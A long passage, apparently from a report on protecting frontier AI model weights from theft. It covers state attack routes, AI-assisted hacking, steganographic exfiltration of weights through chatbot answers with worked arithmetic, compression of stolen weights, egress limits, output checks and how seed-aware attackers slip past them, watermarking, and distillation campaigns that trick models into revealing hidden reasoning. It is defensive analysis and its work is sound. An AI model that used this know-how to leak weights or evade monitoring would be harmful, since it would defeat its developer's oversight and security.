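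### Routes that only states are likely to manage

RAND counts eight routes as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3, with a score of 1, but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its table of scores has nine. The counts agree if one leaves out military takeover, which gets above 1 only for OC5. The other eight, with their scores for OC4 and OC5, are:

- getting past physical access controls, such as guards and locks (3 and 5)
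- placing an agent as a job candidate (3 and 5)
- putting pressure on the organisation as a whole (3 and 5)
- armed break-in (2 and 4)
- side channels, which reveal secrets through a machine's power use, radio emissions or sounds (2 and 3)
- breaking into tamper-resistant hardware (2 and 3)
- model extraction, or working out the weights from the model's answers (2 and 3)
- deliberate backdoors in security products or standards (2 and 2)

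Five of the eight involve buildings, equipment or people, which a software company's security team may have little experience protecting. The score for armed break-in looks too high. The scores are meant to account for whether an attacker would accept the risks, and it is hard to believe that a foreign state would have a better than 60 per cent chance of carrying out an armed raid on an American data centre.

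The division between states and other attackers looks different for algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five attacker classes to the theft of these secrets and identified 44 routes. Their experts rated the routes involving people as highly feasible even for OC1, the least capable class.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk, and their views of ordinary hacking varied little. They disagreed more about physical attacks, supply chains, human intelligence and access to isolated networks. According to RAND, they were especially divided over side channels and direct access to zero-days at scale.

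The dispute over side channels is partly about how much data they could leak. Many experts thought leaked signals are far too slow to transmit terabytes of weights. But the key that decrypts those weights is tiny, although an attacker who gets the key through a side channel still needs another way to get the encrypted file.

The argument over zero-days is about how many a state holds at once. An attacker with two can get through two layers of defence, and one with fifty may also be able to disable the monitoring software. RAND notes that Chinese law requires people to report newly found flaws to the state, and that the American government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep secret for its own use. An earlier RAND study found that a typical zero-day goes about five years before an outsider discovers it. Large stockpiles are therefore plausible, although nobody outside the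 agencies knows their size.

Most experts agreed only that they were very unsure about AI-specific attacks. Their opinions also differed much more about OC4 and OC5 than about OC1 to OC3, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers that matter most here. The scores are too pessimistic for a company that guards its weights well, because they assume a victim with only basic security. They could also be too optimistic, because RAND expects capable states to have methods that its experts had never heard of, and many of its national-security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

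### Which states can do this

RAND does not list the states that belong in OC5, but it gives some idea of their size. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. A former FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. Headcounts and budgets are poor measures of skill, but the United States and China almost certainly have OC5 capacity, and Russia probably does too. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military intelligence service for NotPetya, a 2017 attack that caused an estimated $10 billion in damage worldwide.

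The American security firm CrowdStrike links more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions at technology companies to China, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*. That share covers only intrusions that CrowdStrike saw and could attribute, and an American firm is not well placed to count American operations.

#### American operations and Chinese accusations

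The best-documented case of a state breaking into a foreign technology company for its secrets is Shotgiant, an NSA operation against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The NSA got into servers at Huawei's headquarters, learned how its routers and switches worked, and monitored its executives' communications, according to a *New York Times* article carried by Harvard's Belfer Center. One aim was to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese army. ITPro's *NSA hacked into Huawei servers, according to reports* adds that the operation began in 2009 and obtained source code for several products and information on 1,400 customers. The evidence includes the NSA's own slides, available in the ACLU's *Huawei Powerpoint Slides* (2014). American officials have long said that they don't pass stolen trade secrets to American companies, but this offers little protection to a foreign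 AI developer whose models the NSA considers a security matter.

China makes similar accusations about more recent operations, with less public evidence. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said it had solid evidence that the NSA had infiltrated the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who said that Washington had never responded. It also cites an unnamed expert who alleged that a group called NightEagle steals information from Chinese AI, large-model and semiconductor companies, and took emails from one victim for nearly a year.

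Another source on NightEagle is the Chinese security firm QiAnXin, which described the group in 2025. Risky Bulletin's *Chinese researchers claim to find new North American APT* reports that the group also went after source code and backups, both useful places to look for a model. QiAnXin named no country but placed the hackers on North America's west coast because they worked only from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Beijing time. In summer, those hours are 6 a.m. to 3 p.m. in California and 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on the east coast, which looks more like an office day. Hackers can choose their hours to mislead, so working hours are weak evidence of who employs them.

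In August 2026, American law enforcement seized internet domains that it said Chinese state hackers had used against critical infrastructure and other sensitive networks. Beijing called the accusation a smear, according to CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026).

### What AI has changed since 2024

RAND marked seven of its 38 routes as likely to change very quickly: deceiving employees, cracking passwords and all five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark the discovery of zero-days, which turned out to be one of the skills AI improved most visibly.

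In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Anthropic had the logs, but outsiders could not check most of its account.

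Other reports describe smaller steps in the same direction. The *Annual APT Report 2025* from the security firm Trend Micro dates the first practical use of language models inside active malware to that year and links one example to Russia. A China-aligned group then used AI to improve a publicly available attack on a WordPress plugin, according to the firm's *2026 H1 APT Report*. Hugging Face was the AI company that OpenAI's models broke into during testing in July 2026.

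#### How large was the jump with Mythos?

Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and had chained several flaws into a single attack. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model in simulated networks where an attack takes many steps, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement. As Quinn emphasised on the technology site Digit, the tests could not establish whether the model could successfully attack a well-defended system, which is where a developer's weights should be kept.

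Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an assessment by a research institute that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a flaw in code from developing an exploit, which means working out how to use the flaw. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. Some observers had thought the two models equal, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cites outside tests that put a security version of GPT-5.5 level with Mythos. Epoch AI attributes some of this apparent parity to comparisons with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos and to tests on which both models had nearly reached the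 maximum score.

The gain in finding flaws is less certain. The number of serious flaws recorded among 21 major organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and that much extra searching with older models might have found many of the same flaws. The best counterexample is curl, a free data-transfer program that is among the most heavily checked in the world. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier AI tools.

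#### Do attackers gain more than defenders?

Defenders have advantages in finding flaws. They can search their own source code before releasing it, while an outsider may have only the finished product. They can also pool their money, as the companies with early access to Mythos did. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, said that the latest models had done a year's worth of penetration testing, or authorised practice attacks, in under three weeks. Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that Mythos scans code much faster and helps experienced staff reduce false alarms. Early users told Axios that people still had to direct such models.

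Exploit development, where the evidence of a jump is strongest, helps attackers more than defenders. A defender can fix a flaw without building a working attack, although building one confirms that the flaw is real. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it against everyone who has not installed the patch. RAND cites flaws in remote-access equipment that attackers exploited within days of the patch. In early 2024, automated scans found known security problems on about 40 per cent of websites. A model that turns a patch into an attack in hours would make delays in installing patches far more dangerous. Epoch AI expects that if such models become widely available, companies will have to patch much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks.

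AI therefore probably favours attackers against organisations that patch slowly, at least for now, and may favour defenders that patch quickly. A leading AI developer should be able to patch quickly, because it has skilled engineers and can use its own best model before anyone else. That head start may be short, since outsiders were using Mythos on the day it was announced. The developer also depends on suppliers that may patch much more slowly. On a generous count, only about a quarter of RAND's 38 attack routes depend on flaws that a code-scanning model could find. The rest include bribery, planted employees and stolen equipment.

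AI may also blur the classes of attacker, which are defined by how many skilled people and how much money they have. For direct access to zero-days at scale, RAND gave OC3 a 2, OC4 a 4 and OC5 a 5. A criminal gang with a model that finds and exploits flaws could move towards a state's score on that route without hiring anyone. The strongest states already had the top score, so AI mainly lets them run more operations at once and at lower cost.

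## How terabytes of weights could be moved out unnoticed, and how limits slow this

An attacker who has broken into the servers that hold a model's weights still has to get the file out. Most stolen secrets, such as a customer list or a company's source code, are small enough to leave in minutes among ordinary traffic. The weights of a model the size of GPT-4, at roughly 3.6 terabytes, would fill a one-gigabit-per-second connection for eight hours. A developer should notice a transfer that large, but only if it measures what leaves its servers.

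Knowing what normal traffic looks like also helps the defender. A server that runs a model takes in prompts and sends back answers in a fixed format, so even simple inspection can catch outgoing data of any other kind. Brown and colleagues caution that the load on such servers varies widely, which gives an intruder some cover.

The attacker's main advantage is that the developer serves the model to the public. The machines that hold the weights must send customers a large flow of answers all day, so the developer can't cut off their outgoing connections. An attacker who controls those machines can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers and collect them through fake customer accounts.

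Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that how much a leak matters depends on its speed. If 10,000 compromised servers each send out one ten-thousandth of the weights, the theft is over before anyone can react. A leak that takes weeks gives the security team time to find it, and one that takes years may deliver an obsolete model. Most of the defences below try to slow a theft from hours to years.

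### The arithmetic of a slow leak

Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days a thief would need with a simple formula:

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

- T is the time in days to get the whole model out.
- M is the size of the weights in bits.
- c is the fraction of that size left after compression, so c = 1 means no compression.
- E is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day.
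- N is the number of accounts the thief controls.
- s is the share of the bits in those accounts' answers that can carry stolen data.

If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft on any given day, a thief who needs T days to move the weights out has a (1 − p)^T chance of finishing unnoticed.

For M, the researchers use the GPT-4-sized model described earlier, with 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. They assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, which makes E 240,000 bits. The thief has 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 per cent of an assumed 100 million daily users, because a larger number of fake accounts would be easy to spot. They set s at 0.1 and p at 0.001. Without compression, the sum is:

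E × N × s = 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10⁹ bits a day

T = 2.88 × 10¹³ ÷ 4.8 × 10⁹ = 6,000 days

Chance of success = 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent

Without compression, the theft would take more than 16 years and almost certainly fail, so a thief would have little reason to attempt it. If the thief can compress the weights to 1/32 of their size, the time required (T) falls to 187.5 days and the chance of success rises to about 83 per cent.

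The type of output matters even more than compression. A 1.5-megabyte image contains as much data as 500 pages of text. The table shows how T changes as the average user receives more kinds of output, with everything else unchanged.

| What the average user receives each day | E, in bits | T without compression | T at c = 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 187.5 days |
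| The same plus one image | 12.24 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 242.64 million | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 9.24 billion | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The later rows assume that images, speech and video leave from the machines that hold the language model's weights. A developer can avoid this by generating them on separate machines, linked to the language model's machines by a low-bandwidth connection. The language model's machines then send out only text, so the first row applies.

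The weakest input is p, which Brown and colleagues call "highly situational". If the defender has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each day instead of 0.1 per cent, the thief's chance of getting the compressed model out through text falls from 83 to 15 per cent. The formula also keeps p constant however much the thief sends, although heavier traffic should be easier to notice. It also assumes that part of a model is nearly worthless. RAND is less sure, because many large models use only some of their parts for each token, and a quarter of the weights might already provide dangerous capabilities. The formula is therefore better for comparing defences than for predicting how long a real theft would take.

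### How far the weights can shrink

Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size means storing half a bit per weight instead of 16. Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, often to four bits per weight, but they can't go much lower because the compressed model has to work well and quickly. A thief can compress further because he can repair a badly damaged copy later with some extra training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

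Brown and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They compressed the model, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the amount used to train the original. They then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects in which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Version of the model | MMLU score, per cent |
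|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits per weight | 56.5 |
| 2.03 bits per weight | 55.5 |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 54.9 |
| 0.58 bits per weight | 48.4 |
| Random weights, with the same repair training | 25.6 |

The last row is a control. It shows that the repair training alone taught the model nothing useful for the exam, so the knowledge in the other versions must have survived in the compressed weights.

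Compressed about 14 times, to 1.15 bits per weight, the model lost only 1.6 points. The paper rounds this compression up to 16 times. But the 83 per cent chance of success assumes half a bit per weight, and the nearest version tested, at 0.58 bits, lost 8.1 points, or about a quarter of its margin over random guessing. Stealing the 1.15-bit version by the text-only route would take about 431 days, with a 65 per cent chance of success.

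The results for a larger model, Qwen2-7B, were worse. Its score fell from 70.5 to 65.5 at about three bits per weight and to 48.5 at about one and a half bits. However, the researchers repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, so too little training may explain part of the drop.

The paper also suggests that large models may compress by a factor of 100 or more. The evidence comes from Meta's Llama-3-70B, whose weights could shrink 160-fold with little average error. The researchers lacked the computing power to evaluate that model fully, so they did not establish that the compressed version still works. A low average error could hide damage to the few weights that matter most. The largest model they compressed and fully tested has 7 billion weights, while the hypothetical target has 1.8 trillion. Defenders should plan for 14-fold compression,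 which has been demonstrated, and treat 100-fold as a possibility.

In its 2024 advice, RAND allows for some compression. It tells developers to assume that a thief needs only four bits per weight, and suggests setting limits as if the weights took up at most a tenth of their actual size, and preferably less. For the GPT-4-sized model, a tenth is 360 gigabytes. Compressing the weights 14-fold would leave about 260 gigabytes, and 32-fold would leave 112.5, so a developer needs to assume a size below a tenth, as RAND prefers.

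Attempts to make the weights themselves harder to steal have been less successful. Brown and colleagues retrained a model so that its weights would resist compression, but this raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 per cent. They also examined a scheme that keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, but found that a thief could largely undo this with standard algebra.

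### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave in a given time. Its great attraction is that it only has to count bits, not recognise which of them are stolen. If the cap is built into the hardware, for instance with a cable that cannot carry more, it holds even when the attacker controls every computer behind it.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) made an early detailed case for such limits. He argued that a developer's best model probably wouldn't write vastly more tokens over its lifetime than it has weights, because if customers wanted that much output, the developer would do better to spend more on training a stronger model. Most of the text a model handles is also input, which never needs to leave the building. Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, gave a 25 per cent chance that limits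 could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful layer of defence.

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about a terabyte. A cap on outgoing data high enough to serve customers would therefore let the whole model out in about a day. The paper mistakenly counts a trillion tokens at two bytes each as 500 gigabytes instead of two terabytes. Correcting this raises the estimate to about four terabytes of text a day, but GPT-4 probably takes up nearly that much, so about a day remains a fair guess.

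That day is a worst case, in which the thief uses the entire outgoing line and customers complain because they get no answers. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only a small fraction of the traffic. In the text-only example above, the service sends three terabytes a day in total and the thief gets one five-thousandth of it, so the theft takes 6,000 days instead of 1.2. The cap sets a minimum time for the theft, and the security team has to find the thief within that time.

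#### The dispute among RAND's experts

RAND recorded a "heated debate" about limiting the output of systems that can read the weights. Some of its experts thought limits extremely useful and easy to combine with normal business. Others thought them ineffective and sure to severely harm legitimate use.

RAND's proposed caps help explain the disagreement. They are part of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which describes the protection needed against the attacker category with the same number. At SL4, the machines holding the weights should send out no more than about 5 per cent of the weights' size per year across all their connections. For a 3.6-terabyte model, that is 180 gigabytes a year, or half a gigabyte a day. The service in the text-only example sends out 6,000 times as much. No popular chatbot could run under such a cap without an extraordinary improvement in how it sends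 its answers.

Limits on outgoing data are easier to apply to a research team than to a public service, because most of the team's results can stay inside. At SL3, RAND suggests a limit of about 1 per cent of the weights' size per year for staff who run their own code on the weights. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network used for training and research, and several people must approve every transfer. These limits look demanding but workable for internal systems, though the strictest caps are probably impractical for public services. A looser cap can still be worth having, and Anthropic says it already uses egress limits.

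Some of RAND's numbers need more work. It also suggests letting up to 50 approved researchers take out one gigabyte a month each. Together they could remove 600 gigabytes a year, far more than 1 per cent of any model RAND had in mind.

#### Shrinking the answers

A developer can lower the cap by compressing its model's answers. Greenblatt proposes putting copies of a small model, one the developer can accept losing, on both sides of the barrier. The copy inside predicts what the large model will write, so the developer sends out only the corrections, and the copy outside uses them to reconstruct the full text.

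*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* reports that a general-purpose small model compressed real chatbot conversations to 18 per cent of their original size, and versions adapted to particular subjects compressed them to 9 per cent. The developer could then set the cap about ten times lower, so the worst-case theft would take ten days instead of one. Asking the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible before compression roughly doubled the saving on mathematics and coding problems.

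The researchers also tried a version of Twenty Questions. A small model attempts a problem, asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its answer. A copy of the small model inside the barrier can work out the same questions, so only the ten one-bit answers have to leave. This closed 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on easier tests, but only 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. If it worked every time, it could extend the worst case to 250 days. It is not ready for customers because it would give them wrong answers too often.

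Compression also helps the thief. If the developer shrinks its answers tenfold and the thief shrinks the weights 14-fold, the worst-case time for the theft falls from ten days to about 17 hours. Small models are even harder to protect by limiting outgoing data. Many companies adapt a public model with a private add-on of perhaps 100 megabytes, and a team that sends out a gigabyte a day could lose one in less than two and a half hours. RAND warns that such limits may stop being a practical defence if small models become dangerous enough to need guarding.

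### Checking answers against a trusted copy

Besides limiting how much data leaves, a developer can check whether the model really wrote it. A language model chooses each token partly at random, based on a starting number called a seed. Given the same prompt and seed, the same model should write the same answer. A server that hides stolen data in an answer has to change some of the tokens, so the answer no longer matches what the model would have written.

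Rinberg and colleagues propose that the developer log every prompt, seed and answer, and have a separate, trusted server rerun a random selection. Rerunning takes less computing time than writing the answers did, because the trusted server can process a finished text in a single pass. The selection can also be small. If 1 per cent of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

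Honest answers don't always match either, because computers round numbers and the order in which a chip adds them changes the last digits. Two tokens that are almost equally likely can therefore swap places. In the experiments, this left the next token uncertain about 2 per cent of the time. The checker has to accept any token that rounding could plausibly have produced, and a thief can hide data in the choice between them. He can send at most one bit when the checker would accept two tokens, and nothing when it would accept only one. Adding up these limits over a whole answer gives the most data that could leak, whatever method the thief uses.

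The researchers measured that ceiling on four open-weight models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check would let through less than 0.5 per cent of the information that the answers could otherwise carry. That slows a theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

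The check would make the thefts in the earlier table about 20 times slower, not 200 times. The 200-fold figure compares the check with a thief who can fill every token with stolen data, but the thief in the formula already manages only a tenth of that, so s falls from 0.1 to 0.005. The compressed, text-only theft would then take 3,750 days instead of 187.5, and its chance of success would drop from 83 to about 2 per cent. This conversion is rough because the two papers measure the capacity of text differently, but the improvement is still large and requires only some extra computing.

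#### False alarms

The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of less than 10⁻² (1 per cent), but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent (0.01 per cent). The lower figure is almost certainly right, because the paper's graphs show the rate in per cent and the abstract seems to have left out the per cent sign.

Even the lower false-alarm rate is a problem, because it applies to each token. At one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, an honest answer of 500 tokens has about a 5 per cent chance of triggering one. Over 250 such answers, at least one false alarm is practically certain.

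Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) confirmed the problem in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. They tested a rule that raised the alarm at the first token the earlier method classed as dangerous. The rule flagged between 98 and 100 per cent of harmless series of 250 answers. It also missed every series from a simple attacker who did not know the seed, because the method classed that attacker's tokens only as "suspicious". Rinberg and colleagues, however, had deliberately let each developer decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

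The newer method adds up weak evidence across answers. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent, as long as harmless traffic continues to resemble the traffic used to set it up. In tests on four models, it detected the simple attacker every time, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch because he can make his changes look like rounding errors. The method caught every such series on one model at a leak of 0.026 bits per token, but on another model it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

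A leak that slow is nearly useless for stealing a large model. Moving even the version compressed to 1/32 of its size would take about 60 years through the 200,000 accounts in the earlier example, each receiving ten pages of text a day. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each, and would be enough for a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights to decrypt them.

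#### What the developer has to trust

The bound on the leak holds only under demanding assumptions. The trusted server must run its code honestly, and the log must be complete and safe from tampering. The attacker must not be able to choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. Every outgoing answer must belong to a real prompt. The scheme doesn't cover physical theft or signals hidden outside the text, such as in the timing of replies.

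Trusting the checking server is the hardest part. An attacker who can take over the servers that generate the answers may also be able to take over the one that checks them, which holds its own copy of the weights. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the checking server on separate hardware, with simple code that rarely changes, and letting almost nothing out except its verdicts. It is easier to secure than the main service because it doesn't have to be fast or communicate with customers. A developer could also run several checking servers, each managed by a different team.

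The check can prevent a leak only if the developer holds back each answer until it passes. Otherwise, the data has already left by the time the check flags it. The experiments covered only text, so a service that sends images from the same machines would need another way to check them.

### Marking the weights

A forensic watermark is a hidden mark in the weights that lets an owner recognise a stolen copy. It can show which copy the thief took and when, and so where the developer's security failed, but it doesn't slow the theft.

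Brown and colleagues spread a 128-bit message across randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model. The message records the time and can also identify the data centre or server. The changes are tiny, and adding them takes a tenth of a second on a single chip, so a developer could give every copy its own mark. The message includes spare bits for correcting errors. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, less than 3 per cent of the raw bits had changed, and the researchers recovered the message in full.

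They consider watermarking the most attractive of the defences they studied, and for the effort it takes, it probably is. But their test of 1.2 million tokens was mild, since their own method of repairing a compressed model used a billion. They also didn't check whether the mark survives that compression or a deliberate attempt to remove it. A thief who compresses each weight to about one bit may destroy the mark without knowing it was there.

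The owner also has to get hold of the stolen weights to read the mark, because the model's answers don't reveal it. The owner can get them after a public leak, or when the police seize a rival's computers. An intelligence service that runs the model on its own machines won't hand over a copy to inspect.

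## Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Limits on outgoing data and checks on answers guard against stolen weights hidden in a model's traffic, but they don't protect against a customer who collects answers for distillation. The customer never sees the teacher's weights, and every answer is genuine, so a check against a trusted copy would find nothing wrong.

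Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. They object when a competitor secretly distils their models on a large scale, which they call adversarial or illicit distillation.

### From prompts to a trained student

The copier first chooses prompts. Random questions would waste money, so a good set focuses on skills the student lacks, such as repairing large programs or using software tools over many steps. In an example from Anthropic, the copier asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Variations of this request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, though one alone looks harmless. Prompts can also come from real users. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) alleges that the Chinese electronics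 company Xiaomi replayed its own customers' conversations to Claude to see how it would have handled them.

Next, the copier collects the answers and, if possible, the reasoning behind them. Recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace makes better training material than a bare answer because it includes the approaches the model tried and abandoned. American developers therefore usually hide the raw trace and show customers a summary. Copiers try to get around this by asking the model to explain its reasoning at length or by tricking it into repeating the hidden trace.

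The third step is filtering, in which the copier removes wrong answers, duplicates and refusals. The copier can test code automatically by running it, and can also use the teacher for some of the filtering. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, sent captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up, in 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June 2026.

Finally, the copier trains the student, usually by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more likely. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces the sum

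L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. A token to which the student gave a 10 per cent chance adds about 2.3 to the sum, and one to which it gave a 90 per cent chance adds only 0.1. In the 2015 paper that gave distillation its name, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google had the student match the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, which carry more information than the answer alone. Commercial services rarely reveal all these probabilities, so an outsider has to make do with the text.

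The teacher can also score several answers that the student writes, and reinforcement learning then rewards the student for the better ones. Anthropic says DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 reasoning model, used Claude this way.

### How the copy differs from stolen weights

Someone who steals the weights has the complete model at once, while a distiller has only a collection of text and still needs a good model to start from, along with the chips and engineers to train it. The student learns most about the tasks that the prompts cover and may remain well behind the teacher elsewhere. It also may not inherit the teacher's safeguards. A thief has to train away the refusals that come with stolen weights, but a student learns to refuse only if its training data contains refusals, which the distiller has an incentive to filter out.

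Distillation does not require breaking into anything, although the copier may use a false name or somebody else's credit card to become a customer.

Queries can reveal some of a model's actual weights, but so far only a small part of them. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. That layer turns a list of *h* internal numbers into a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens the model can write. Because all those scores are computed from only *h* numbers, anyone who collects more than *h* lists of scores can work out *h* and then the layer itself, up to a change of coordinates. *h* was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. The researchers estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack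 did not reach the layers beneath, and OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block it.

### The campaigns that American companies and agencies allege

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. In a memo to American lawmakers on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on models from OpenAI and other leading laboratories, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports.

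Anthropic published more detail on 23 February, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

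Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence. It said it had matched internet addresses and data attached to the requests, traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and found details that fit the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the records behind these claims. It competes with the accused companies and used the disclosure to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

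In an April memorandum, the White House's science and technology office similarly accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

#### The June letter about Alibaba

In a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June, Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Scott and Warren are the leading members of the Senate Banking Committee, and Anthropic wrote to them ahead of a hearing on AI. Reuters saw the letter, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

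Simple division shows why such a campaign is hard to spot:

28.8 million exchanges ÷ 45 days = 640,000 a day

640,000 ÷ 25,000 accounts ≈ 26 exchanges per account a day

A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send that many. Some accounts sent more than the average and others fewer, but a company that looked at each account separately could have missed most of the campaign.

#### The September advisory and Anthropic's second report

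On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies say the six companies have done this since at least late 2024, through the model makers' own services, cloud providers and resellers. They also say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

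Two days later Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Five were also in the advisory, and the other two were Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic did not name StepFun, which was in the advisory. The table compares Anthropic's two public disclosures.

| Company | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
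| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

The Alibaba figure overlaps with the June letter's, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. At its peak, the traffic Anthropic attributed to Alibaba reached nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account, which is far more conspicuous than 26. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Alibaba again did not immediately respond, according to the Reuters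 report in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much training data a company gained. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models', and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The forwarding also exposed customers' secrets to an American company. Anthropic says it found login details for a Russian government database, and surveillance footage from Chengdu that a user probably affiliated with the Chinese army had asked Moonshot's model to analyse.

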